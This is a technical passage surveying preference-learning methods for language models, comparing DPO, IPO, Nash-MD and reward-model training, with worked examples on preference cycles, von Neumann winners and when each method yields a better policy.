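Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues found a weakness in DPO when people almost always prefer one response to another. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the difference in utility between two responses is the logarithm of the odds that people prefer the first, which grows without limit as the probability of that preference approaches 1. If people always prefer a₁ to a₂, the difference is infinite, and the optimal policy never produces a₂ for any finite β. The KL penalty therefore no longer limits how far the policy moves from the reference policy on that pair.

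Preference data often look this certain even when people's actual preferences are mild. Suppose 80% of people prefer a₁. If three people compare the pair, there is a 51% chance that they all choose a₁, which looks the same as a preference of 100%. If only one person compares it, the recorded preference is always 100% for one response or the other. Fisch and colleagues point out that preference data often contain just one judgment per pair, while the policies have billions of parameters to fit those judgments.

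Fisch and colleagues studied the case where no response appears in more than one pair and the policy can set each response's probability separately. They showed that the DPO loss then reaches its minimum as the probabilities of all rejected responses approach zero, provided that every preferred response keeps some probability, however small. If the only comparison is that Y is better than X, a policy that chooses Z 99% of the time, Y 1% of the time and X almost never fits the data as well as possible, even though nobody has judged Z. A larger β can slow the policy's progress towards such a solution but cannot change the outcome.

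The two-stage method would have the same problem if its reward model fitted the data perfectly. According to Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, it is more robust in practice because developers regularize the reward model, which therefore underfits the data and gives finite differences in reward. The KL penalty can then keep the policy close to the reference model. DPO has no separate reward model, so it loses this protection, though stopping training early can partly replace it.

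Fisch and colleagues' remedy is to bring back the reward model but not reinforcement learning. They fit a reward model, then train the policy so that differences between its implicit rewards match those between the reward model's scores. If the reward model scores a₁ 3 points above a₂, the policy's implicit rewards should also differ by 3, and training penalizes any larger difference. A more cautious version uses several plausible reward models and trains the policy for the worst case among them. These methods performed better than DPO on biased preference data and about as well on unbiased data.

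Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues instead changed what the policy maximizes. Their objectives each apply an increasing function to the probability that a response wins a comparison, average the result over rival responses, and subtract the KL penalty. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, choosing the log odds as this function gives the same optimal policy as DPO. But the log odds rise steeply near certainty, so raising a win probability from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 2.3, while raising it from 0.5 to 0.6 adds only 0.4.

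Their method, *identity preference optimization* (IPO), uses the win probability itself, which cannot exceed 1. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) gives the loss for one comparison as

( β log(π(a₁ | s) / π_ref(a₁ | s)) − β log(π(a₂ | s) / π_ref(a₂ | s)) − 1/2 )²

The DPO loss on a comparison keeps falling as the difference between the implicit rewards grows. The identity preference optimization (IPO) loss is lowest when the difference is exactly 1/2, so even a unanimous preference has a limited effect. If 80% of people prefer a₁ and 20% prefer a₂, the targets of 1/2 and −1/2 average out to 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.3.

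The table shows how much each method multiplies the reference policy's odds of choosing a₁ over a₂. It assumes that β = 1, that a₁ and a₂ are the only responses, and that they appear equally often in the comparisons.

| Share of people who prefer a₁ | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 80% | 4 | 1.35 |
| 99% | 99 | 1.63 |
| 99.9% | 999 | 1.65 |
| 100% | Unlimited | 1.65 |

A smaller β makes the changes under IPO larger but still finite. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues confirmed the difference in simple artificial problems with a few possible actions. These experiments show that the mechanism works, but not how much it matters for language models.

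IPO also produces a different policy from DPO when the data are plentiful and the Bradley–Terry model is correct. Suppose X wins 39% of its comparisons with responses drawn from the reference policy, Y wins 55% and Z wins 70%, counting a comparison between identical responses as half a win. IPO uses these win rates as the rewards. With β = 1, the IPO policy chooses X, Y and Z with probabilities of 0.44, 0.31 and 0.24, while the DPO policy chooses them with probabilities of 0.26, 0.32 and 0.42. Lowering β to 0.25 changes the IPO probabilities to 0.28, 0.32 and 0.39, so the same value of β does not keep both policies equally close to the reference policy.

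IPO doesn't need the Bradley–Terry model, because a response has a win rate whether or not any utility function fits people's preferences. But that win rate depends on which other responses it is compared with. If the comparisons had included Z more often and X less often, all three win rates would have been lower, even though nobody's preferences had changed.

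## Preference cycles and solutions that need no utility function

If people's preferences form a cycle, it isn't clear which option a policy should choose. For methods that don't use utilities, such as IPO, this problem is more basic than the choice of rivals.

### When a utility function exists

A utility function can represent preferences over finitely many options if every two options are comparable and the preferences are *transitive*, which means that if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. One such function sets each option's utility to the number of options it is at least as good as. Wirth and colleagues write that a utility function always exists if no two trajectories are incomparable, but transitivity is also necessary. Every pair in a preference cycle is comparable, yet no utility function can represent the cycle.

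A utility of this kind only ranks outcomes, but an agent facing uncertain outcomes also needs to know how much better one is than another. Von Neumann and Morgenstern, whom the survey cites, derived utilities whose differences are meaningful from further conditions on preferences between gambles. One condition is that anyone who prefers A to B must also prefer a gamble that might yield A to an otherwise identical gamble that might yield B.

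The Bradley–Terry model is even more restrictive, because its utilities must reproduce the probability of every choice. The judge described earlier preferred Y to X two times in three, Z to Y two times in three, and Z to X nine times in ten. These preferences are transitive, but no Bradley–Terry utilities can reproduce all three probabilities.

A Bradley–Terry fit can even get a transitive order wrong. Suppose people prefer A to B and A to C 51% of the time, and B to C 99% of the time. If the learner sees each pair equally often, the best fit makes each option's predicted number of wins equal its actual number, so it ranks options by total wins. A's win rates add up to 1.02 and B's to 0.49 + 0.99 = 1.48. The fit therefore puts B first, although a narrow majority prefers A to B. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) cites a similar failure of Elo ratings,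 the chess scores that use the same formula.

Suppose A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with probability 2/3. Each option's win rates add up to 2/3 + 1/3 = 1, so the best fit gives all three the same utility and predicts a probability of one half for every pair. Its average loss is 0.693, the same as for a coin flip, and more data cannot bring it down to the 0.637 achieved by predicting the true probabilities.

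For the fitted utilities to be equal, the data must also contain each pair equally often. If the data contain A against B twice as often as each other pair, the best fit puts A first and predicts that A beats B 57% of the time. If they contain B against C twice as often, B comes first. Munos and colleagues point out that a reward model depends in this way on which responses people compared. A preference model estimates a separate probability for each pair, so it avoids this problem if it is flexible enough and has enough data.

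### Where cycles come from

A single judge can produce a cycle by ignoring small differences. Suppose the coffee robot makes three trips. The first takes 60 seconds and delivers a cup that is 80% full, the second takes 66 seconds and delivers 85%, and the third takes 72 seconds and delivers 90%. The judge prefers the faster trip unless the times differ by less than ten seconds, in which case the judge prefers the fuller cup. The second trip beats the first and the third beats the second, but the first beats the third because it is 12 seconds faster.

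Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015) point out in *Contextual Dueling Bandits* that a group can also produce a cycle when every member is consistent. Suppose one person ranks three responses A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Then two out of three prefer A to B, two out of three prefer B to C, and two out of three prefer C to A. These are the same probabilities as in the cycle above.

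Even if everyone agrees on a complete ranking of trajectories, policies can still form a cycle. Number nine trajectories from 1, the worst, to 9, the best. Three policies each produce one of three trajectories with equal probability:

- The first policy produces 2, 4 or 9.
- The second policy produces 1, 6 or 8.
- The third policy produces 3, 5 or 7.

The first policy beats the second in five of the nine possible pairings, because 2 and 4 each beat 1, and 9 beats 1, 6 and 8. The second beats the third in five, because 6 beats 3 and 5, and 8 beats 3, 5 and 7. The third beats the first in five, because 3 beats 2, and 5 and 7 each beat 2 and 4. Each policy therefore beats the next in the cycle with probability 5/9.

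The judge's choices are consistent, and the cycle comes from ranking policies by how often they win. If we used the trajectory numbers as utilities, all three policies would average 5. Ranking policies by average utility can't produce a cycle, whatever utilities we choose. *Reinforcement Learning* calls these cycles a crucial problem for ranking by wins, because there may be no best policy.

### Winning often and expected utility

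Win rates can also produce a clear winner that has lower expected utility. Suppose one policy always earns a utility of 1, and another earns 2 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. The second wins 60% of the time, but its expected utility is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 10 = −2.8. The coffee robot's short route posed the same problem.

The right measure depends on the task. In *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning with Skew-Symmetric Bilinear Utilities*, Gilbert, Zanuttini and colleagues give the example of a racing driver who may go off the track by driving too fast. A driver who wants only to win against others on the same track should maximize the probability of winning. With rewards, somebody would have to choose a penalty for going off the track, and different penalties lead to very different driving. For a hospital or a delivery robot, though, the size of a loss usually matters.

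The conflict arises only when something, such as chance in the example above, prevents the agent from simply choosing the best outcome. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, note that if people's choices follow a utility function and actions have no random effects, the two measures agree on the best policy.

A restriction on the available policies can have the same effect. Munos and colleagues consider three responses with Bradley–Terry utilities of 0, ln 9 and ln 2. An unrestricted policy should always choose the second, whether the goal is expected utility or win rate. Suppose instead that a policy must choose the first response exactly twice as often as the second. Choosing the first with probability 2/3 and the second with probability 1/3 gives an expected utility of 0.73, compared with 0.69 for always choosing the third, but the third response beats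 this mixture 50.5% of the time. A language model can choose its responses directly, but similar restrictions may apply to it because its parameters affect many prompts at once.

### Choosing among policies that form a cycle

The simplest definition of a best option is a *Condorcet winner*, an option that beats every other. No such option exists when the leading options form a cycle. Busa-Fekete and colleagues therefore also use the *Smith set*, the smallest non-empty group whose members all beat every option outside it. If there is a Condorcet winner, it is the only member of the Smith set. In a cycle of three, all three options belong to the set, which is correct but doesn't help the agent choose between them.

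Their race between policies ranks each policy by how many rivals it beats, which is known as the Copeland rule. The Borda rule ranks each option by its average win rate. Dudík and colleagues object that adding copies of an option can change the winner under both rules. Suppose we add an exact copy of B to the cycle with probabilities of 2/3. A now beats two rivals, while B, its copy and C each beat only one. A also has the highest average win rate, 5/9, so it wins under both rules, although the options themselves have not changed. A Bradley–Terry fit to equal numbers of comparisons would also put A first, because it ranks options by total wins. The problem matters in policy search because a large class of policies may contain many that behave identically.

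Dudík and colleagues propose the *von Neumann winner*, which may choose at random among several options. It is a set of probabilities w such that, for every option b,

Σ w(a) × Pr(a beats b) ≥ 1/2,

where the sum runs over all options a. In the three-option cycle, choosing each option with probability 1/3 satisfies this condition exactly. Against A, for example, the mixture wins with probability (1/2 + 1/3 + 2/3) / 3 = 1/2, counting A against itself as half a win. If we add the copy of B, the two copies share B's probability and the result is otherwise the same.

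A von Neumann winner always exists, which we can show by treating the choice as a game. Two players each pick an option without seeing the other's pick, and each player's score is their probability of winning minus one half. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, each player has a mixed strategy that guarantees a best possible expected score. One player's gain is the other's loss and both have the same options, so that score is zero. A player using this strategy therefore wins at least half the time, whatever the other player does. If both players use it, neither can do better by switching, so the pair of strategies is a *Nash equilibrium*. Busa-Fekete and colleagues showed that, under certain conditions, the result extends to continuous sets of policy parameters if the agent may draw its parameters at random before each trajectory.

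The probabilities are not always equal. Gilbert and colleagues use three six-sided dice. Die A shows 4 on five sides and 1 on the other. Die B shows 3 on five sides and 6 on the other. Die C shows 2 on three sides and 5 on three. A beats B with probability 25/36, while B beats C and C beats A with probability 21/36 each. The best mixture chooses A and B with probability 3/13 each and C with probability 7/13. In a three-way cycle, each option's share is proportional to the winning margin between the other two, so C gets the largest share because A beats B by the largest margin.

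Voting theorists have long studied this idea under the name *maximal lotteries*. According to Wang and colleagues, it is the only rule that meets two standard requirements: population-consistency, which concerns what happens when two groups of voters merge, and composition-consistency, which concerns what happens when similar options are added.

A mixture protects the agent only on average. If the agent draws option A from the three-option cycle, two thirds of people would still prefer C. That may be acceptable for a chatbot's wording but hard to justify for a patient's treatment.

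### Adding the strength of a preference

A von Neumann winner computed from win rates ignores how bad its losses are. In the 1980s, Fishburn developed a theory of *skew-symmetric bilinear utilities*, which can account for this without giving each outcome its own utility. The theory uses a function φ(x, y) that measures how strongly someone prefers x to y, with φ(y, x) = −φ(x, y). To compare two policies, we average φ over the pairs of outcomes they produce.

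This family includes both of the earlier measures. The comparison gives expected utility when φ(x, y) is the difference between two utilities, and win rates when φ is 1 for every win and −1 for every loss. In the choice between a sure 1 and the gamble on 2 or −10, the sure option is better by 0.6 × (−1) + 0.4 × 11 = 3.8 under expected utility, while the gamble is better by 0.2 under win rates. More generally, the sure option is better whenever someone's preference for 1 over −10 is more than 1.5 times as strong as their preference for 2 over 1.

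φ can contain cycles, like the preference margin that Colaço Carr and colleagues use, but somebody has to specify or estimate the strength of preference for each pair of outcomes. A judge who only says which option is better reveals the sign of φ but not its size.

*Solving MDPs with Skew Symmetric Bilinear Utility Functions* (Gilbert, Spanjaard and colleagues) shows how to find the best policy when the environment is known. This policy is again a Nash equilibrium and may be a mixture. *Complexity of Solving Decision Trees with Skew-Symmetric Bilinear Utility* (Gilbert and Spanjaard, 2017) shows that allowing such mixtures also makes the computation easier. The best plan for a decision tree can be found in polynomial time if random choices are allowed, but the problem is NP-hard if they are not, so an efficient general method is unlikely in that case.

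In the model-free paper, Zanuttini and coauthors handle unknown environments with *fictitious play*. In each round, the agent treats the outcomes it has recorded so far as its opponent and looks for the policy that does best against them. This turns the search into an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, because each outcome now has a numerical reward, which is its average φ against the recorded outcomes.

 

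In the dice game, suppose the agent has rolled die A two thirds of the time and die B one third. Against a roll drawn from this record, a 4 wins with probability 7/18, ties with probability 10/18 and loses with probability 1/18, so its reward is 7/18 − 1/18 = 6/18. A 1 has a reward of −16/18. Die A is the best response because it has the highest average reward, 7/54, so the agent rolls it next and updates the record. Over many rounds, the record approaches the equilibrium mixture.

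### Preference models for language models

Munos and colleagues returned to preference models, this time for language models. They use a single model that takes a prompt and two responses and predicts the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first, so they don't need a separate classifier for each pair of actions. Developers can start with a language model prompted to choose between the two responses, then train it on human comparisons.

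The policy plays against a rival policy. The policy's score is its win rate, minus β times its own KL divergence from the reference policy, plus β times the rival's KL divergence from that reference. Munos and colleagues proved that this game has exactly one Nash equilibrium.

They argue that an equilibrium represents a divided population better than a utility function does. In their example, one group prefers Y to X, a second prefers X to Z, and a third prefers Z to Y, and each group is indifferent between the other pairs. If the first group makes up 30% of people and the others 35% each, X has the highest Bradley–Terry utility, so a policy that maximizes utility always chooses X. If the first group grows to slightly more than a third, it always chooses Y. The equilibrium changes gradually with the group sizes. At the original sizes, it chooses X and Y 35% of the time each and Z 30%.

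This comparison leaves out the KL penalty. With the penalty, nearly equal utilities would hardly move the policy from the reference policy, so there would be no sudden switch. The policy would still reflect the reference policy more than the population's preferences.

Their algorithm, *Nash-MD*, finds the equilibrium as follows:

1. Create an opponent by mixing the current policy with the reference policy. The opponent's probability for each response is proportional to π(a)^(1 − ηβ) × π_ref(a)^(ηβ), where η is the step size.
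2. Calculate each response's win rate against this opponent.
3. Multiply the opponent's probability for each response by exp(η × win rate), and rescale the results so that they add up to 1. This is the new policy.
4. Return to step 1 with the new policy.

Suppose X beats Y, Y beats Z, and Z beats X, each with probability 2/3, and the reference policy gives X, Y and Z probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. In the first round, the opponent is the reference policy. X has a win rate of 0.517 against it, Y 0.450 and Z 0.533. With η = 1, the update changes the probabilities to 0.508, 0.285 and 0.207. If β is 0.01, the equilibrium gives each response a probability close to one third. DPO would keep the reference policy at any β, because the best Bradley–Terry fit gives the three responses equal utilities.

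Mixing in the reference policy prevents the policy from endlessly circling the equilibrium, as it can in simpler forms of self-play. There, when X becomes common, Z starts to win, which then favours Y. The average policy over all rounds may converge, but using it could mean storing many large language models. With suitable step sizes, the latest Nash-MD policy itself approaches the equilibrium. After T rounds, its KL divergence from the equilibrium is at most 8 / (β²(T + 1)), so halving β can quadruple the number of rounds needed.

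A language model has too many possible responses for step 2, so in practice the algorithm samples one response from the policy and one from the opponent. It then uses the preference model's prediction, minus the KL penalty, as the reward for reinforcement learning.

Munos and colleagues tested this on summaries of Reddit posts, with the language model PaLM 2 Large as the judge. They varied the reference policy's weight in the opponent from 0 (pure self-play) to 1 (an opponent that never changes). The table shows how often each policy beat one trained with a reward model.

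| Weight of the reference policy | Win rate against the reward-model policy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 48.9% |
| 0.125 | 59.8% |
| 0.25 | 51.9% |
| 0.375 | 56.1% |
| 0.5 | 50.1% |
| 0.625 | 43.6% |
| 0.75 | 28.4% |
| 1 | 14.8% |

Pure self-play with the preference model did slightly worse than training with the reward model, so using a preference model was not an advantage by itself. The choice of opponent mattered much more. The policy trained only against the reference policy also beat it least often, 94.3% of the time. This may be because an easy opponent no longer helps a policy distinguish good responses from better ones once the policy wins almost every comparison. Munos and colleagues warn that the experiment does not show which approach is better, because they did not tune each method separately and the reward and preference models may differ in quality.

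Other researchers have simplified or extended the game. Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sample several trajectories from one policy, compare them with each other, and reward each trajectory by the share of comparisons it wins. According to Munos and colleagues, a version of IPO that compares new responses during training also approximates a Nash equilibrium. In 2024, Shani and colleagues extended the approach to multi-turn conversations. Kaufmann and colleagues describe work by Ye and colleagues that also covers learning from a fixed set of comparisons.

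In 2025, Liu and colleagues described DRPO, a method that combines a preference model with a model of the reference policy to protect against errors in the preference model. Its estimates converge on the right values if either model is correct.

### How often preferences cycle

The case for these methods depends partly on how common cycles are. Wang and colleagues cite Tversky's 1969 experiments as evidence that human preferences can be intransitive. Gilbert and colleagues call intransitive choices widely observed, and Dudík and colleagues cite evidence that problems without a Condorcet winner arise regularly in practice. These claims establish that cycles occur, but not how often they occur when people compare a language model's responses.

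If three people each rank three responses at random, only 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings (5.6%) produce a majority cycle. Shared tastes make cycles rarer, but a prompt with many possible responses gives many more chances for one to occur.

The summarization experiment gives some indirect evidence, because Munos and colleagues published the win rates between all 14 of their policies. Only two of the 364 possible groups of three policies form cycles, whereas about a quarter would if a coin flip had decided each pair. In one of the two cycles, the reward-model policy beats pure self-play 51.1% of the time, self-play beats a policy based on averages of earlier ones 51.2% of the time, and that policy beats the reward-model policy 51.0% of the time. Margins this small could easily be chance. The policy with a weight of 0.125 beats all the others, so it is a Condorcet winner.

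The Bradley–Terry model also fits some of these results well. The policy trained against a fixed opponent beats the reference policy 94.3% of the time, and the reward-model policy beats the fixed-opponent policy 85.2% of the time. Multiplying the odds gives a predicted win rate of 99.0% for the reward-model policy against the reference policy, which matches the observed figure. For the best policy, the same calculation gives 98.8%, and the observed figure is 98.2%.

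This supports the reply that a single score is often good enough. The support is limited because the judge was a language model and the win rates are averages over many prompts, in which cycles among responses to a single prompt could cancel out.

Cycles in a population can also be explained without giving up utilities, because each person can have their own utility function, as the three people who ranked A, B and C differently do. Liu and colleagues describe personalized reward models, which predict a different utility for each person or group. These models can reproduce the cycle by combining the groups' choices. A simpler model, in which people share one utility function and differ only in how reliably they follow it, cannot reproduce the cycle, because a majority would always favour the option with the higher utility.

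Personalized utilities can describe how people disagree, but if one policy has to serve everyone, somebody must still decide whether it should maximize average utility, protect the least satisfied group, or choose a mixture that no alternative beats.

### Whether preferences are harder to learn from than rewards

Wang and colleagues conclude that learning from comparisons need not be much harder than learning from rewards if people's choices follow a utility function. They place an interface between the judge and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. The interface keeps a set of all reward functions that fit the judge's answers so far. When the algorithm needs the reward of a trajectory, the interface returns the value from these functions if they all give roughly the same one. Otherwise, the judge compares the trajectory with a fixed one several times, and the interface converts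 the share of wins into a reward and discards the functions that no longer fit.

The algorithm then needs no more trajectories than it would with true rewards, as long as it still works when the rewards contain small errors. The number of judgments needed depends on the complexity of the reward function and the accuracy required, not on how many trajectories the algorithm uses.

The guarantee is weaker when some choices are nearly certain. The upper limit on the number of judgments is proportional to 1/α², where α is the smallest slope of the curve relating differences in reward to choice probabilities. For the logistic curve, raising the largest possible difference in reward from 5 to 10 multiplies 1/α² by more than 20,000.

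Wang and colleagues also proved that the best policy can be impossible to identify if the learner doesn't know this curve, or if the judge never makes mistakes. In the earlier gamble, a perfectly reliable judge always prefers 2 to 1 and 1 to −10. The judge would give the same answers if the worst outcome were −0.1, but the gamble would then be the better choice, with an expected utility of 1.16.

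If preferences follow no utility function, the learner can look for a von Neumann winner. Wang and colleagues do this by running two copies of the task, each controlled by its own learner. If the judge cares only about the final state, each learner can use an existing algorithm for rewards that change unpredictably. After each round, the judge compares the two final states, and the learner whose state is preferred receives a reward of 1 while the other receives 0. If each learner's total shortfall grows no faster than the square root of the number of rounds, halving the permitted error takes about four times as many rounds.

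When the judge cares about the whole trajectory, the paper uses a different algorithm that needs further assumptions about the structure of the environment and the preferences. Most of the added difficulty lies in deciding what counts as the best policy and knowing how the judge's answers relate to it, because existing reinforcement learning methods can do much of the rest.

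## Why the two routes can end in different policies

DPO and the two-stage method are guaranteed to give the same policy only under ideal conditions, which language models don't fully meet. Theorists have relaxed these conditions one at a time and found that the better method depends on which condition fails.

### A policy with a single dial

The derivation of DPO assumes that the policy can set the probability of each response separately. A language model cannot do this, because it has far more possible responses than parameters and each parameter affects many responses.

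Shi and colleagues study a very small case of this problem. A policy chooses between three responses, A, B and C, and has one adjustable number, θ. The probabilities of A, B and C are proportional to e^θ, e^−θ and 1. Raising θ makes A more likely and B less likely, and C's probability always lies between theirs. The reference policy has θ = 0, which makes all three equally likely.

Suppose A and B both have a true reward of 12, C has a reward of 0, and β is 1. Without the dial, the best policy would choose A and B about half the time each and score 11.59 on the KL-regularized objective. With the dial, a policy can make C less likely only by also making A or B less likely. If θ must stay between −2 and 2, the best policies are at θ = −2 and θ = 2. At θ = 2, the policy chooses A 87% of the time, C 12% and B 2%. Its expected reward is 10.59 and its KL penalty is 0.66, so it scores 9.93. The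 two-stage method finds one of these two policies if its reward model has learned the true rewards, because the second stage searches for the highest-scoring policy available.

DPO stays at θ = 0, with a score of 8. Its implicit rewards for A, B and C are θ, −θ and 0, apart from a shared constant. People almost always prefer A to C and B to C, and they split evenly between A and B. But any θ that puts A above C puts B equally far below C, so under this restriction people's choices are best predicted by θ = 0, which ties all three.

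Shi and colleagues prove a general version of this result, assuming unlimited comparisons and perfect optimization. If the reward model can represent the true reward but the policy cannot represent the optimal policy, the two-stage method does at least as well as DPO, and in some cases better.

Online DPO, which compares responses from the current policy, does not necessarily close the gap. In a test on the three responses, it used PILAF, a way of sampling pairs that makes online DPO approximate direct optimization of the KL-regularized objective. Once θ rises above 0, comparisons between A and C push it higher. But the comparisons between A and B, which tie, and between B and C, which B wins, together push θ back more strongly. Training therefore returns to θ = 0.

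### The same preferences in different pairs

DPO can even leave a policy worse than the reference policy. In *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) use the same one-dial policy but give A, B and C rewards of 1, 2 and 0, so B is the best response. The reference policy has an expected reward of 1.

DPO provably picks the implicit rewards whose predicted choice probabilities are closest to the true ones, measured by KL divergence with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. If the policy can match the true probabilities for every pair, the weights don't matter. Otherwise, DPO fits common pairs at the expense of rare ones.

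The table shows the policy that DPO approaches at β = 1 as one pair comes to dominate the comparisons. The other pairs still appear often enough for an unrestricted reward model to learn all three rewards.

| Policy | A | B | C | Expected reward | Expected reward minus KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DPO, mostly A against C | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.85 | 0.58 |
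| DPO, mostly A against B | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 1.20 | 1.12 |
| DPO, mostly B against C | 0.02 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 1.75 | 1.09 |
| Two-stage method | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.25 | 1.42 | 1.15 |

When most comparisons are between A and C, DPO sets θ to 1 to match the odds that people prefer A to C. This cuts the probability of B from 33% to 9%, although people prefer B to both A and C. People's preferences are the same in every row, and only the choice of pairs differs. The two-stage method uses the comparisons only to fit the rewards, and with enough data an unrestricted reward model recovers the same rewards whichever pair is most common.

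Gopalan and colleagues propose a correction called AuxDPO, which adds an adjustable number to the implicit reward of every response in the training data. These numbers can account for preferences that the policy cannot express. A constraint prevents them from accounting for differences in reward that should change the policy. In the example, a small move away from the reference policy should depend only on the difference between the rewards of A and B, so the added numbers can account for C. Gopalan and colleagues prove that AuxDPO approaches the two-stage solution for large β, which keeps the policy close to the reference policy.

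In one experiment, Llama 3.1 8B was trained on a general preference dataset and tested on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. Accuracy rose from 25.4% to 27.1% with DPO and to 39.3% with AuxDPO. The experiment did not include the two-stage method, so it is unclear whether AuxDPO reached the policy it is designed to reach.

### When the reward model is the limited one

Suppose instead that the restriction is on the reward model, which must score C halfway between A and B, while the policy can set every probability freely. If the true rewards for A, B and C are 12, 12 and 0, the best fit gives all three responses the same score. The second stage then has nothing to optimize, so the two-stage method stays at the reference policy and scores 8, while DPO reaches the optimal policy and scores 11.59.

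Shi and colleagues prove that DPO does at least as well as the two-stage method whenever the policy model can represent the optimal policy and the reward model cannot represent the true reward. Unlimited comparisons don't help the two-stage method here, because its second stage uses only the fitted reward.

If both models are too limited but can express the same reward functions, the two methods again give the same policy. Online DPO can then outperform both. Suppose A, B and C have rewards of 24, 12 and 0, and both the policy and the reward model have the one-dial restriction. DPO and the two-stage method settle at a θ of about 0.76 and score 15.6. Online DPO moves to the limit of θ = 2 and scores 20.3, because A appears in more of the comparisons as it becomes more common, and it wins nearly all of them.

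When the reward model and the policy model are limited in different ways, either method can produce the better policy. In one construction, a more flexible reward model even leads to a worse policy, because the policy's restrictions prevent it from using the better reward well.

They checked these predictions on GPT-2 Large, a language model with 774 million parameters, using an existing harmlessness model as the true reward. They weakened the reward model by training only its last block and output layer, and weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its blocks. The two-stage method did better than online DPO when only the policy was weak, and worse when only the reward model was weak. It also did worse when both were weak, probably because the weakened reward model was more limited than the weakened policy.

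In practice, developers don't choose which model will be inadequate. Shi and colleagues argue that it is more likely to be the policy, because a policy has a harder function to learn than a reward model of the same size. A reward model scores a finished response. A policy writes one token at a time, so it has to judge each token by the responses that could follow. The optimal policy multiplies the reference probability of each token by a factor proportional to exp(q/β), where

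- for the last token, q is the reward of the response;
- for an earlier token, q is β × log(average of exp(q′/β)), where q′ is the value of the next token and the average is over the reference policy's choices.

Suppose β is 1 and an opening word can be followed by one of two endings, with rewards 0 and 4. If the reference policy chooses the ending with reward 0 nine times in ten, the opening word has q = log(0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × e⁴), or about 1.85. If it chose each ending half the time, q would be about 3.3, although the rewards are the same. The policy therefore has to learn values that depend on both the rewards and the reference policy's probabilities.

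### Responses missing from the comparisons

Fisch and colleagues show that when implicit rewards can grow without limit, DPO can minimize its loss while mostly producing a response nobody has judged. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) show in *The Importance of Online Data* that a similar failure is possible even when the implicit rewards are nearly correct for every response the reference policy produces.

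Suppose the reference policy produces A and B half the time each and never produces C, β is 1, and the implicit rewards of A and B are both too low by 0.1. The difference between them is still correct, so no comparison of A with B can reveal the error. But each response has only e^−0.1, or 90.5%, of its optimal probability. The missing 9.5% can go to C, in which case the KL penalty is infinite and the policy scores minus infinity on the objective that DPO is supposed to maximize. A real language model gives every response some probability, so its penalty would be finite but could still be very large.

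The two-stage method computes its penalty on responses that the current policy generates, so producing C would immediately raise the penalty. Song and colleagues prove that if all the reward model's scores lie between −R and R, the final policy's KL divergence from the reference policy is at most 2R/β. Moving away from the reference policy can raise the expected score by at most 2R, so if the penalty were larger than that, the reference policy would achieve a better objective value.

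They use this limit to compare how much each method can fall short of the optimal policy. Let ε be the average squared error of the fitted reward on the reference policy's responses. The guarantees have the form

- DPO: shortfall at most of the order of C_all × √ε;
- two-stage method: shortfall at most of the order of C_near × √ε.

C_all is the largest factor by which any policy could raise the probability of any response above its reference probability. If the reference policy gives some response a probability of one in a million, C_all is at least a million. C_near is the largest such factor among policies within the KL limit, so it is never larger than C_all and may be much smaller. It can still be large, because KL divergence is an average and allows a very large increase for a rare response.

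The second guarantee holds only if the scores are bounded, and developers often bound them by clipping or rescaling. If the reward model could give C an unlimited score, the two-stage method would fail too.

Song and colleagues also tested whether DPO improves with the same kind of penalty. Their method, HyPO, adds a KL penalty, computed on responses that the policy generates during training, to the DPO loss on the fixed comparisons. It requires no reward model or further judgments. They trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, and GPT-4 judged the summaries. Compared with DPO, HyPO reduced the KL divergence from 69 to 49 and raised the win rate from 44.4% to 50.5%. The win rate was still below published results for PPO, so the missing penalty probably explains only part of the gap between DPO and PPO.

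Even with good coverage, DPO can make a policy worse if the policy is too limited. This happened in the one-dial example of Gopalan and colleagues, where the reference policy gives each of the three responses a probability of one third, so C_all is at most 3. The example doesn't contradict the guarantee above, because the guarantee assumes that the implicit rewards are accurate, and a one-dial policy cannot make them accurate for all three responses.

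Shared parameters can also help with responses that nobody has compared. Suppose people compare only B and C, and prefer C with odds of e to 1. The one-dial policy matches this by setting θ to 1. The probability of B falls to 9% and that of C to 24%, while A rises to 67% though nobody has judged it. Song and colleagues use an example with this structure to explain why DPO often lowers the probability of both the preferred and the rejected response. The policy has generalized correctly if A is better than C, but has moved towards a bad response if A is worse, and the comparisons can't be used to tell which has happened.

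### How many comparisons each method needs

The two methods can also differ when both models can represent the truth but the data are limited. Shi and colleagues show this for responses of two tokens. In their task, d features describe each token, and the reward for the first token depends on only k of them. The models are linear in these features. If n is the number of comparisons, the average squared error in the fitted reward differences behaves as follows, ignoring constants and a term for the chance of an unlucky sample:

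| What the learner fits | Error |
|---|---|
| Reward model limited to k nonzero weights | At most k log d / n |
| Reward model with a penalty on the size of its weights | At most √(k log d / n) |
| Policy, by any method | At least d / n, once n is of the order of d² |

When only a few features affect the reward, a reward model can make use of this but a policy cannot. The policy's weights for the first token must also account for the second tokens likely to follow, and this adjustment depends on the reference policy and can involve every feature. The difference disappears if each response is a single choice and both models are linear in the same features.

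The result is less dramatic with realistic numbers. According to Liu and colleagues, the language model LLaMA 7B represents a response with 4,096 features. Shi and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Yao and colleagues in which an effective reward model used between 4.2% and 7.5% of its features. For d = 4,096, this puts k log d between about 1,400 and 2,600. If we ignore the constants, learning the reward model takes between a third and two thirds as many comparisons as learning the policy.

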